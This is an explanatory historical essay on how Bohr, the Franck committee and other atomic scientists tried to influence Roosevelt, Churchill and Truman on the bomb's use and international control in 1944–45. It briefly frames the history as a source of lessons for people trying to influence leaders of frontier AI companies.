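# Scientists' attempts to steer nuclear weapons decisions, and what they imply for influencing AI leaders

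## The bomb project and the people who decided

Between 1944 and 1946, several scientists who had helped build the atomic bomb or advised the officials in charge of it tried to change how the United States and Britain would use the weapon, share knowledge of it and control it after the war. Four of these attempts are fully documented. Beginning in 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made his case in person to President Franklin Roosevelt and Prime Minister Winston Churchill. In June 1945, a committee of scientists in Chicago under the physicist James Franck wrote a report against bombing Japan without a prior demonstration. The following month, the physicist Leo Szilard gathered signatures for a petition to President Harry Truman. In March 1946, a group that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for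 the State Department. The report proposed a form of international control, meaning that an authority above individual states would hold atomic materials, plants or weapons. The scientists mostly failed, at least in the short run, and the reasons are still disputed.

The episode also interests people who work on artificial intelligence. Like the atomic scientists, employees and advisers of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, are insiders with knowledge or access that the public lacks. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) with technologies like AI in mind, but he advised readers to treat the history as "another traveller's journey in a nearby land" and not as a map.

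### What a bomb requires

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus. One fission releases very little energy, so a bomb needs a chain reaction, in which each fission frees neutrons that cause more than one further fission and the number of fissions grows exponentially. Uranium-235 and plutonium are the two materials that can sustain this reaction in a bomb. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so separating it is extremely laborious. A nuclear reactor makes plutonium from the common uranium-238, and chemists can then extract it.

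Both routes needed enormous plants. By Ord's figures, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the uranium separation took place, absorbed 60 per cent of the project's money, and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State another 20 per cent. All the scientific work together came to 8 per cent. At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 125,000 people. The later control schemes rested on these facts. Uranium ore is too common for any state to corner for long, even though the United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore when the war ended. A plant the size of Oak Ridge, on the other hand, is something that inspectors can find and that an international body could own. (Small teams later made gas centrifuges work, at about fifty times the efficiency of the wartime methods, so this advantage shrank.)

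### From the laboratories to the President

Scientists ran the early work. In December 1941, according to the official account *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, a small group directed it under Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's wartime research office, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard. The Army took over in 1942. It set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August and in September gave command to Leslie Groves, an Army engineer soon promoted to general. The whole secret programme, with its British and Canadian partners, became known as the Manhattan Project.

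Groves reported through a Military Policy Committee made up of Bush (with Conant as his alternate), an admiral, another general and Groves himself. According to a wartime report that the National Security Archive has published, the committee was responsible for both the manufacture of atomic bombs and "the plans for their use as a weapon". A Top Policy Group handled broad policy. Its members were Vice-President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant. The President had authority over both groups. A laboratory scientist who wanted to raise a policy question through ordinary channels therefore had to go through a laboratory director, then Groves, then Stimson.

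In 1941 Roosevelt had chosen to keep policy inside that top group, and Bush then told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord calls this a large mistake because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking about the subject, while the politicians gave it little time. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, Bush expected scientists to have better access to decisions under the Military Policy Committee, set up in 1942.

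Bush and Conant had real access to Stimson, and in September 1944 they wrote to him about the danger of an arms race and the need for international inspection. *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (William Burr, 2005) cites historians who trace that memorandum to the two men's worry that Roosevelt believed in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly. The working scientists had no such access. Groves thought their contribution was crucial, but *Groves and the Scientists* (Stanley Goldberg, 1995) says he saw it as one of many critical components.

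Britain also had a formal voice. Stimson chaired a Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) show that on 4 July 1945 Field Marshal Wilson agreed, on behalf of the British government, to the use of the bomb against Japan.

### Compartmentalisation

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" and wanted people to know all that their own work required, but no more. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the regulations allowed a person to have classified information only if he needed it for his work, and only as much of it as the work required. The regulations also called for small teams whose members could neither inspect nor discuss other teams' work.

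The same principle governed communication between sites. In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the physicist who directed the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the Met Lab), to settle what information the lab could exchange with Los Alamos. Their agreement named the individuals who could exchange data and ruled out exchanges about production reactors, military weapons and development schedules. For the most sensitive questions, it allowed only a visit to Chicago by Oppenheimer or a designated group leader. The Franck Report and the Szilard petition both came out of the Met Lab, where most staff had no regular way of learning from Los Alamos how soon a bomb would be ready. Any judgement on the timing of their protests has to take this into account.

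Secrecy also limited whom a scientist could address. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) reports that workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, nobody travelled between sites without Groves's permission, and censors read the mail at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific colloquia there, but that openness did not extend beyond the site. The press and Congress offered no outlet either. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to carry nothing about atomic energy. Stimson and Bush briefed three leaders of the House in February 1944 and four senators in June, and those leaders kept nearly all their colleagues from knowing what the money was for.

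Most recorded complaints about compartmentalization from the period concern lost time in the laboratory. Szilard told a congressional committee after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because "the two two's were in a different compartment". Franck granted in September 1945 that the Army officers had to be unrelenting, though at a "stiff price" in wasted talent. The political effect of secrecy was more profound. *The Manhattan Project* describes officials' ability to make decisions with little regard for normal peacetime politics as an overwhelming advantage of secrecy. This also left insiders who wanted to reopen a decision without the usual means of pressure.

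The project's secrecy was far from perfect. Its official history counts more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Soviet intelligence knew more about the bomb than most of Washington did. By Ord's account, it had a summary of the main British study of the bomb in September 1941. Truman, who became President on Roosevelt's death, learned the full scope of the project only on 25 April 1945.

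### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

In early May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up the Interim Committee to advise the President on the bomb. Stimson chaired it, with his assistant George Harrison as his alternate. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state soon afterwards, was Truman's personal representative. Ralph Bard came from the Navy Department and William Clayton from the State Department. The other three members, Bush, Conant and Karl Compton (Arthur's brother), were scientists or engineers who had become administrators. Marshall and Groves attended several meetings without being members.

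Accounts differ on what the committee was asked to do. The official charge, as reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), covers wartime controls, publicity, postwar research and legislation, but does not mention how to use the bomb on Japan. The Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb* includes recommending the proper wartime use among the committee's tasks. The committee did discuss the question on 31 May and 1 June, and on 6 June Stimson brought Truman its advice to use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning.

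Groves later claimed that the group's purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show the public and other nations that the War Department had not decided alone. He was not a neutral witness, since the group could have limited his own authority. Still, Arthur Compton also remembered the use of the bomb as "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning.

The committee's scientific advisers, known as the Scientific Panel, were Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. All four held senior posts in the project. They could tell their staffs that the committee existed and that the panel had complete freedom to give it views, which made the panel the official link between the laboratories and the policy makers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, officials also wanted to calm discontent among the scientists. That is plausible,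 but the museum's two examples, the Franck Report and the Szilard petition, date from after the panel's first meeting with the committee on 31 May.

In June, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) endorsed direct military use of the bomb in the *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*. By July, the committee was considering a request that the panel study future research, according to the *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* (1945).

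Neither body had decision authority, the formal power to make a choice rather than advise on it. The President held that power, but Groves's report for the briefing of 25 April stated that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan". Burr sets out historians' disagreement over how much Truman actually decided. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made a real decision, choosing between forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein finds that he never questioned the assumption that the bomb would and should be used, and Robert Norris describes a decision not to override existing plans.

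Plans for using the bomb were still open to revision in the summer of 1945, at least when Stimson, the Secretary of War, objected to them. A committee of officers and scientists under Groves had placed Kyoto in its highest category of targets. Stimson refused to have the city bombed, and Truman supported him at Potsdam in July (National Security Archive, 2017).

### Chronology, 1939–1949

| Date | Event |
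|---|---|
| January 1939 | News of the discovery of fission becomes public |
| October 1939 | Roosevelt, prompted by a letter from Albert Einstein and Szilard, forms the Uranium Committee |
| September 1942 | Groves takes command of the Manhattan Project |
| 2 December 1942 | The Met Lab's experimental reactor sustains a chain reaction |
| 12 April 1945 | Roosevelt dies and Truman becomes President |
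| 25 April 1945 | Stimson and Groves brief Truman on the bomb |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany's surrender takes effect |
| 9 May 1945 | The Interim Committee holds its first meeting |
| 16 July 1945 | The Trinity test in New Mexico, the first atomic explosion |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 9 August 1945 | The United States bombs Nagasaki |
| 14 August 1945 | Emperor Hirohito accepts the Allied terms of surrender |
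| 1946 | The Atomic Energy Act establishes the civilian Atomic Energy Commission |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

Fear of a German bomb had been a main reason for starting the project, and that fear ended three months before Hiroshima. The United States first used the bomb only three weeks after the Trinity test. The Interim Committee met with industrialists on 1 June 1945 and came away believing that the United States led the Soviet Union by three to ten years in bomb production. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.

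### Comparing the four attempts

The attempts can be compared by asking what the scientists requested, what channel they used, how long before the decision their request arrived, who had the authority to decide, and what happened.

The channel matters because gatekeepers, the officials who control whether a message reaches the decision-maker, can stop an appeal without answering it. It is harder to judge how early an appeal must arrive. The Franck Report reached Washington about two months before Hiroshima, but if Norris is right, that may have been too late, because the real choice lay in much older plans.

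A sympathetic hearing from a head of government is a weaker result than a law, treaty, institution or settled practice that survives a change of leaders and circumstances. A private understanding with Roosevelt could lapse when he died in April 1945, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission, created by statute, outlasted the Truman administration. Groves's security system also counts as a durable result, since the Federation of American Scientists traces the template for secret government programmes during and after the Cold War to the Manhattan Project.

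There are several competing explanations for the scientists' failure. One is that they had access to the people in charge but no authority over the decision. Another is that rivalry with the Soviet Union and the momentum of the war left very little that anyone could influence. A third is that the scientists themselves were at fault because they acted too late, were divided and lacked political experience. It can also be argued that they succeeded years later, when governments adopted arms control ideas that they had not taken up in 1945.

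## Bohr's appeals to Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944–1945

Bohr was the first of these scientists to approach the political leaders. He knew nothing about the Manhattan Project until the autumn of 1943, when he escaped from occupied Denmark to Sweden and the Royal Air Force flew him to England. The British told him about the project and asked him to strengthen their side of the joint work with the Americans. He went to the United States late that year as a technical adviser and began almost at once to work on the politics of the bomb.

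The fullest first-hand account is a lecture by Oppenheimer that The New York Review of Books printed in December 1964. Oppenheimer knew Bohr well and quoted from his memoranda, but he was an admirer speaking twenty years later, and he got at least one date wrong, putting the Scientific Panel's first meeting with the Interim Committee on 1 May 1945 instead of 31 May. Official papers on what Roosevelt and Churchill decided provide a partial check on his account.

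### The argument for telling Stalin early

Bohr's first serious question at Los Alamos was whether the bomb was "really big enough", by which he apparently meant big enough to change how states dealt with one another.

He also thought the Anglo-American lead would be short. He had close friends among the leading Soviet physicists and knew how good they were. In a memorandum of March 1945, which Bohr (1950) quoted in *Bohr Letter to UN*, he predicted that simpler production methods would soon put such weapons within reach of any nation with great industrial resources, and that the weapons would become more powerful. He knew by then that thermonuclear reactions might make far larger bombs possible, and he alluded to this discreetly in what he sent the statesmen. (Oppenheimer thought Bohr had expected bomb-making to become easier than it did.) Bohr expected that, as things stood, the wartime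 alliance would not survive the peace and an arms race would follow. In his memorandum of 3 July 1944, he warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security".

Bohr thought preventing the race would take unusual measures. In a passage of the July memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Open Letter to the United Nations*, he wrote that the further the science advanced, the clearer it became that no customary form of control would be enough. By March 1945 he was proposing that scientists everywhere have full access to information about discoveries and that every major technical enterprise, military or industrial, be open to international control. A standing committee of experts would follow new developments and recommend changes to the controls. He called the result an open world. It would allow for personal privacy, but nothing that might threaten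 the world's security could stay secret.

Timing mattered so much to Bohr because no government would accept that much openness from a rival it distrusted. He argued that the powers could judge each other's sincerity only once they had begun to discuss what concessions each would make. He did not claim to know that Stalin could be trusted, but approaching him would provide evidence. Bohr thought the approach also had to come while the Soviet Union was still an ally and the bomb did not yet exist. In March 1945 he warned that if the Americans waited, and especially if rival programmes were well advanced by then, the same proposal would have "the appearance of an attempt to coercion", and no great nation would give in to that. A disclosure made after the first explosion could fail even if it contained the same information, because the country making it would already have the weapon.

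### What he asked for

Bohr's request was small. He wanted Roosevelt to talk privately to Stalin, directly or through authorized representatives, about the problems the bomb would create and the need for common responsibility. Governments would explain the matter to the public only if the two sides reached some agreement and the bomb turned out to work.

Bohr did not propose stopping the project or handing over designs at this first stage. In 1944 he did not oppose using the bomb either, and in the July memorandum he set aside the question of what part it might play in the war. He later went further, writing in 1950 that until the end of the war he had urged governments to begin international cooperation before any question of using atomic weapons could arise.

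In 1944 Bohr was asking Roosevelt to start a conversation, but later descriptions often make the request larger. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, writes that he urged sharing the technology openly with all nations, and according to *The Manhattan Project* he favoured "full publicity". These accounts confuse his first step with his long-term goal. The confusion is understandable, since the open world would eventually have had very few technical secrets, and a wary official could reasonably ask where the process would stop.

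### The route to the two leaders

Bohr bypassed Groves and Stimson, the regular route to the President. His chief British supporter was Sir John Anderson, the Chancellor of the Exchequer and minister in charge of the British atomic project. By Oppenheimer's account, Anderson knew of Bohr's political purpose and approved of it when Bohr left for America. In Washington Bohr saw the British ambassador, Lord Halifax, and the Danish one, and through them he again met Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice with access to Roosevelt. Frankfurter held no post in the project but had already heard of it in general terms.

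Early in 1944 Frankfurter told Roosevelt about Bohr's ideas. He reported that the President had listened with great interest and wanted Bohr to take a word of encouragement back to England. Bohr returned to London in April believing he carried a message from the President, though he had not yet met Roosevelt and had nothing in writing. Byers places Bohr's meeting with Roosevelt before the one with Churchill, but Oppenheimer places it afterwards, in August.

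In London, the First Secretary of the Soviet embassy told Bohr of a letter from Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist who had worked at Cambridge until his government stopped him from leaving the Soviet Union. Kapitza had heard of Bohr's escape from Denmark and invited him to work in Russia. Bohr concluded that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems. He sent a friendly reply saying that he had other plans.

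Anderson had meanwhile raised the future of atomic energy with Churchill, without success. Bohr's other British contacts were Sir Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. At Churchill's suggestion they also consulted Jan Smuts, the South African statesman. Together they concluded only that Churchill and Roosevelt should discuss the future of atomic energy when they next met.

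Churchill met Bohr in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Cherwell had done nothing to prepare the Prime Minister. Churchill and Cherwell bickered, and Bohr, a poor speaker in such conditions, could hardly get a word in. On 22 May, having asked Churchill's permission, Bohr sent him a short report on his impressions of the American enterprise (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944). Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr also wrote to tell Churchill he had come with a message from the President. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

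Bohr then wrote the memorandum of 3 July, which Frankfurter passed to Roosevelt. The passages Oppenheimer quoted from it do not name the Soviet Union. Bohr wrote of "the various powers" and of excluding no nation, in long sentences that a busy reader could easily take as a general wish for harmony. Oppenheimer remarked that even wise men did not always know what Bohr was talking about.

Roosevelt met Bohr in late August. According to the usual account, which comes from Bohr's side, the President agreed that someone should approach the Soviet Union, thought the chances with Stalin were good and expected Churchill to come round. Bohr left greatly encouraged. He then sent Roosevelt a further note suggesting that scientists from different countries, who had known and trusted one another before the war, might help prepare for such an approach. Oppenheimer suspected that this note did harm, which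 is understandable because Bohr had just been invited to Moscow and was now recommending personal contacts between scientists as a channel.

### The Hyde Park aide-mémoire

Roosevelt and Churchill met at Quebec in September 1944 and then spent two days at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Roosevelt kept no minutes of their Hyde Park talks. The two men recorded their agreement on atomic energy in a short aide-mémoire, which both initialled.

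The text in the US diplomatic record comes from a photograph that Churchill enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. The heading is dated 18 September, but a marginal note by John Martin, Churchill's private secretary, corrects this to "actually 19th". The Office of the Historian's *List of Papers* also gives 19 September, the last day of Churchill's visit.

In the first clause, the two leaders rejected "the suggestion that the world should be informed" about Tube Alloys, the British code name for the project, with a view to an international agreement on control and use. They ordered that it remain in the utmost secrecy. The same clause contains their only statement on using the weapon. They wrote tentatively that a bomb, once it existed, "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese", and that Japan should be warned that more bombs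 would follow the first until it surrendered.

The second clause committed the two governments to full collaboration on Tube Alloys "for military and commercial purposes" after the defeat of Japan, until both agreed to end it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944) omits the words about developing the project for those purposes. This is probably a transcription error, since the words appear in the photographed text and in a later American government paper that the Office of the Historian has published.

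The third clause directed officials to make enquiries about Professor Bohr and to ensure that he was responsible for "no leakage of information particularly to the Russians". Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) includes this wording. The diplomatic record replaces the clause with a row of dots, although the official list of papers names Bohr's activities among the document's subjects.

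Oppenheimer believed that the first clause rested on a total misunderstanding. Bohr had asked for a private talk with Stalin, and the two leaders turned down an announcement to the world. Oppenheimer was right about the wording, but a better understanding probably would not have changed the result. The same clause required the utmost secrecy, which ruled out a private talk as well. In the 1943 *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive), the two governments had also promised not to communicate any information about the project to third parties "except by mutual consent". To keep that promise, Roosevelt needed Churchill's consent before telling Stalin, and Churchill had already shown that he opposed the idea.

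### How Roosevelt could encourage Bohr and then sign

Three days after Hyde Park, Roosevelt called Bush to the White House. Roosevelt's chief of staff, Leahy, and Churchill's adviser, Cherwell, were also there. Bush's record of the meeting, *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), is the best evidence of the President's state of mind, though Roosevelt may have trimmed what he said in front of Cherwell.

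Roosevelt was "very much disturbed" about security. He wanted to know how far Bohr had been taken into the project, whether people trusted him, and how Frankfurter had learned of it. Roosevelt had apparently professed ignorance of the subject when Frankfurter visited him a few weeks earlier, and said he had then seen Bohr briefly and listened. This is hard to reconcile with the story that Frankfurter had brought back the President's encouragement months before. Perhaps Roosevelt was hiding an interest that had become awkward, or perhaps Frankfurter had made too much of some friendly remarks. Either way, Bohr had taken a message to London that Roosevelt did not acknowledge sending.

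Bush believed that Bohr's ideas involved immediate disclosure, use of the bomb as a threat against Germany, and a peace that the British and Americans would maintain through their joint control of the bomb. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr wanted. Bush shared much of Bohr's view but did not realise this during the discussion. He worried that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but kept this to himself because Cherwell was present. By the end of the month, he and Conant had written to Stimson in favour of international inspection.

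Roosevelt's reversal probably had several causes. His encouragement of Bohr, given in a private conversation with no record, bound him to no action, while the partnership with Churchill involved real commitments. According to Bush, Roosevelt favoured complete interchange with the British after the war and wanted to keep their empire strong. If Bush and Conant were right to fear that Roosevelt believed in a lasting Anglo-American monopoly, then the aide-mémoire was close to his real opinion and the talk in August was the exception. He may also have held both views loosely and put off choosing between them.

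The security worry made matters worse for Bohr personally. Bush told Roosevelt that a group of disgruntled physicists had gone to outsiders to try to enforce their own ideas, and that Frankfurter had probably learned of the project through someone connected with that affair. Going around Groves and Stimson had got Bohr to the President quickly, but it also made him look like another indiscreet scientist. Bush and Cherwell both vouched for his discretion and usefulness, and the suspicion faded, but according to Oppenheimer it ended Bohr's communication with Roosevelt. Bohr also never got the meeting he wanted with Stimson.

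Einstein heard of the failure and, according to Byers, suggested that he and Bohr inform leading scientists in the key countries directly. Bohr refused because this would break wartime security rules. He could then work only through official channels, which were now nearly closed to him.

### The addendum of March 1945

Bohr tried once more in a memorandum dated 24 March 1945. The founding conference of the United Nations was about to open in San Francisco, and he feared that the governments would settle the postwar order without mentioning the bomb. He added the detail on inspection and the warning about coercion. He also argued that because the problem was so new, the powers might approach it without the prejudices that blocked agreement elsewhere.

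Oppenheimer did not know whether Roosevelt ever read it. The President died on 12 April, while Halifax and Frankfurter were walking in Lafayette Park and discussing Bohr's hopes. Bush then gave the memoranda to Stimson, who had not seen them before and was about to form the Interim Committee. Bohr left for England in June, unsure whether the memoranda would have any effect.

A disclosure somewhat like the one Bohr had proposed took place at the Potsdam conference in July 1945. Truman walked over to Stalin without his own interpreter, to keep things casual, and mentioned that the United States had a powerful new weapon and was thinking of using it against Japan. By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck. Bohr had wanted the allies to discuss the future before there was a bomb, but Truman made this passing remark a few days after the first successful test and didn't mention control.

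### What Soviet espionage does to the case

When Roosevelt and Churchill ordered an inquiry into Bohr, the secret they were guarding had already leaked to Moscow. *The Manhattan Project* says Bohr knew that the Russians had been aware of the American project since 1942. Oppenheimer said only that Bohr inferred from Kapitza's letter that the Russians were interested. Oppenheimer's account seems safer because he gave the evidence for it.

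Soviet espionage weakens the standard objection to Bohr's case, that telling Stalin about the project would give away the secret, because Stalin already knew the project existed. Neither Roosevelt nor Churchill seems to have considered the harm in staying silent when Stalin could see that his allies were building an immense weapon and keeping it from him.

Telling Stalin still carried some risk. Roosevelt's word that the project would probably succeed would have been stronger evidence than spies' reports that it existed, and might have led Stalin to put more men and money into his own programme.

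One objection to Bohr's proposal is that Stalin already knew about the bomb from his spies, so telling him about it would have given up little and earned little trust. He might have taken a belated announcement as an attempt to find out how much he knew. This objection is strong against simply sharing information, but weaker against the approach Bohr described, which was mainly an offer to work out common control. Spies could not have given Stalin that offer, because nobody had made it. Their reports also gave him a way to check American honesty, since a frank account from Roosevelt would have matched them. At Potsdam, the same comparison would have shown him how much Truman was leaving out.

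So espionage removes most of the argument for silence, and it makes Bohr's case depend less on telling Stalin about the bomb than on what he would be offered. Whether Stalin would have accepted is a separate question. Oppenheimer was loyal to Bohr, but he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope". He still thought the attempt would have done the Americans good, by curing them of their sense of omnipotence and their delusions about what secrecy could achieve.

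### The open letter of 1950

Bohr kept to private channels for several more years. He raised openness with American statesmen in 1946 and again in 1948, when he gave Secretary of State Marshall a memorandum proposing that the United States offer immediate steps towards openness on a mutual basis. He hoped Marshall would announce the offer at the United Nations that autumn, but Marshall did not.

On 9 June 1950 Bohr made his case public in an open letter to the United Nations, which included long extracts from his wartime memoranda. By then the Soviet Union had tested a bomb and the United States had decided to try to build a thermonuclear one. The Korean War began about two weeks after the letter.

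The letter reverses the order of Bohr's wartime argument. In 1944 he wanted governments to agree on control, with openness as part of the arrangement. After four years of fruitless negotiation at the United Nations, he had concluded that no agreement was possible until someone took "a decisive initial step towards openness". He thought the countries that had pioneered the technology were best placed to take it because they had the most valuable information to offer. During the war he had put his faith in statesmen. He now asked individuals as well as nations to create a public opinion that would demand an open world, but no government took up his proposal.

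On the five questions used here to compare the attempts, Bohr did well on everything except authority and outcome. He requested a private approach to Stalin about future control. His channel was personal and reached both heads of government, though it depended on intermediaries and left him exposed when Roosevelt grew suspicious. Frankfurter first spoke to Roosevelt about eighteen months before Hiroshima, and Bohr met the President about eleven months before, so lateness cannot explain the failure. Roosevelt and Churchill had to decide jointly, which gave Churchill, the more hostile of the two, a veto. They rejected the proposal and had Bohr investigated.

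Bohr's appeals had no lasting effect at the time, except through the ideas that Oppenheimer carried into his own proposals in 1946. After Roosevelt's death, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the aide-mémoire, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it.

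## The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel's answer

In June 1945, the month Bohr left for England, seven scientists at the Met Lab wrote to the Secretary of War about the same problem. *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024) recounts that Bohr's long discussions with colleagues had spread his worries through the project, and that he had helped convince James Franck, the group's chairman, that scientists have a social responsibility. Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, had a personal reason to think about the subject because he had worked in the German poison gas programme during the First World War.

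### How the committee came about

Arthur Compton briefed the Met Lab's staff on 2 June, the day after the Interim Committee's second meeting on the bomb, and Franck formed his committee two days later. According to von Hippel, Compton had agreed to the study in May, so some planning may have preceded the briefing. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), Compton told the staff that the Interim Committee wanted to use the bomb without warning. If he did, the scientists knew they were contesting advice that Stimson was about to give the President. But they wrote as though the decision were still open, so he may have told them little more than that the committee existed.

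The other members were Szilard, Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, J. C. Stearns, Franck's research collaborator Eugene Rabinowitch, and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, who had helped to discover plutonium. Rabinowitch drafted the text from a page of notes by Franck, who was less at ease in English. Rabinowitch later credited Franck and Szilard with the emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan. The group finished the sixteen-page report on 11 June, a week after it formed.

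Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote *The Franck Report* because events had made them part of a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger unknown to the rest of mankind. They did not claim authority on national or international policy.

### The argument for a demonstration

Their main argument has six steps:

1. Secrecy, control of uranium ore and industrial superiority cannot protect the United States for more than a few years.
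2. It can therefore protect itself only through an international agreement or by scattering its cities and industry.
3. Every great power has reason to fear nuclear war, so the one obstacle to an agreement is lack of trust.
4. A surprise attack on Japan would destroy much of the trust that exists.
5. A demonstration in an uninhabited place would reveal the bomb without doing this damage.
6. The United States should therefore demonstrate the bomb first and decide afterwards whether to use it on Japan.

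The Franck Report gave most space to the first step of its argument. British scientists already knew nearly everything important, and Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could repeat the American work within a few years. After the war, the project's own staff would disperse to universities and continue related research. The Czech uranium deposits lay outside Western control, and the Soviet Union, which covered a fifth of the earth's land, probably had large reserves of its own. American industry could produce more and better bombs, but fear of being outnumbered might make a weaker rival more likely to strike first. The rival could hide bombs in the major American cities and explode them all at once.

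Little of this would have surprised Stimson, who had told Truman in April that it was practically certain the United States could not keep its monopoly indefinitely (Stimson, 1945, *Memorandum discussed with the President*).

The committee took the alternative of scattering the cities seriously enough to calculate what it would require. It estimated that in ten years' time an attacker with ten tons of atomic explosive could destroy the industry and most of the people in an area of at least 500 square miles. To be safe, the country would have to disperse its people and industry until no 500 square miles were worth attacking. The committee put the area of the United States at six million square miles, which is far too high. It admitted that the difficulties were "staggering", and included the idea to show what would be necessary if there were no agreement.

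The third step is the weakest. The committee had no doubt that Russia too would shudder at the thought of losing Moscow and Leningrad. That is probably true, but a government can fear nuclear war and still prefer having its own bomb to relying on foreign inspectors. The committee offered no evidence about what Stalin wanted.

The Franck committee asked who would trust a country that proposed to abolish such a weapon after preparing it in secret and releasing it suddenly. The committee also compared the bomb with poison gas. The United States had large stocks of gas, but recent polls had found the public against using it even to shorten the war with Japan. Burr cites Martin Sherwin's observation that the committee and Truman's advisers both expected an atomic attack to shock the Russians but drew opposite conclusions. Stimson had written in his diary in May that the bomb would be the "master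 card" of American diplomacy.

The demonstration was to take place in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations, which in June 1945 meant mainly the countries at war with the Axis and did not include Japan. The committee said the United States could later use the bomb on Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum to surrender or to evacuate a particular region.

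### The case for keeping the bomb secret longer

Many summaries of the report stop there, including von Hippel's and the museum's, but the committee also considered what the United States should do if it had little hope of an agreement. Michael Krepon quoted that passage on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011).

The Franck Report argued that if an arms race was inevitable, the United States should delay it as long as possible. The project had taken about three years to complete the first stage of production, which depended on the rare uranium-235. The second stage would convert common uranium and thorium into bomb material, and could yield a substantial stockpile in five or six years. Until then, it was better for other countries to join the race "only reluctantly, on the basis of guesswork", without knowing for certain that a bomb would work. Either an attack on Japan or a demonstration would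 give them that knowledge. The committee therefore thought that if a race was inevitable, even an early demonstration might be against American interests.

In its summary, the Franck Report acknowledged possible drawbacks to keeping the bomb secret. The public might refuse to pay for further development of a weapon it had never seen. Leaks might start an arms race anyway, and other nations might resent the continued secrecy.

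This second argument makes the report harder to dismiss, because a reader who was sure that Stalin would never accept inspection could reject the case for a demonstration and still have a reason not to reveal the bomb over Japan. But the argument has problems. Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years, so the Soviet government did not have to guess. The committee had also just argued that basic information would be hard to keep secret in peacetime, yet a delay of five or six years would have depended on concealing that the bomb existed at all.

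### Two ways of controlling uranium

Franck and colleagues thought international control was difficult but possible, and offered two preliminary schemes for statesmen and lawyers to study. Both schemes required governments to give up some sovereignty.

The simpler one was to ration the ore. Agents of an international Control Board would live at the mines, and each nation would receive too little uranium to separate bomb material on a large scale. This would also rule out nuclear power but leave enough uranium to make radioactive elements for science and industry.

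The second scheme needed more trust. Nations could produce as much as they liked, but inspectors would keep exact accounts of what happened to every pound of uranium mined. This would become harder in the second stage of production, when the same pound of pure material could be used repeatedly to make more from thorium, so the inspectors might have to track thorium as well. A nation could also accumulate pure material legally, then break the agreement and quickly turn the material into bombs. To prevent this, the committee passed on a suggestion that producers be required to dilute the material with other isotopes. The diluted material would still work in power plants, but a government that wanted bombs would first have to develop a purification process, which would take two or three years.

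The Franck Report insisted on real enforcement under either scheme. It argued that no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures, and that any attempt to obstruct the inspectors should count as rejecting the whole agreement.

### How good the forecast was

The committee expected that, without an agreement, the race would be "on in earnest not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It thought other countries might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten years to draw level with the United States if the Americans kept working hard. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima.

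The committee's date was almost exactly right, but it had wrongly assumed that Soviet scientists would retrace the American steps by themselves, which might have taken longer. According to von Hippel, Stalin had started a weapons programme in 1943 because of intelligence about the American and British one. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, later confessed to giving the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The committee was more accurate about what would set off the race in earnest. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the programme the kind of priority that the Americans had given theirs when they feared a German bomb.

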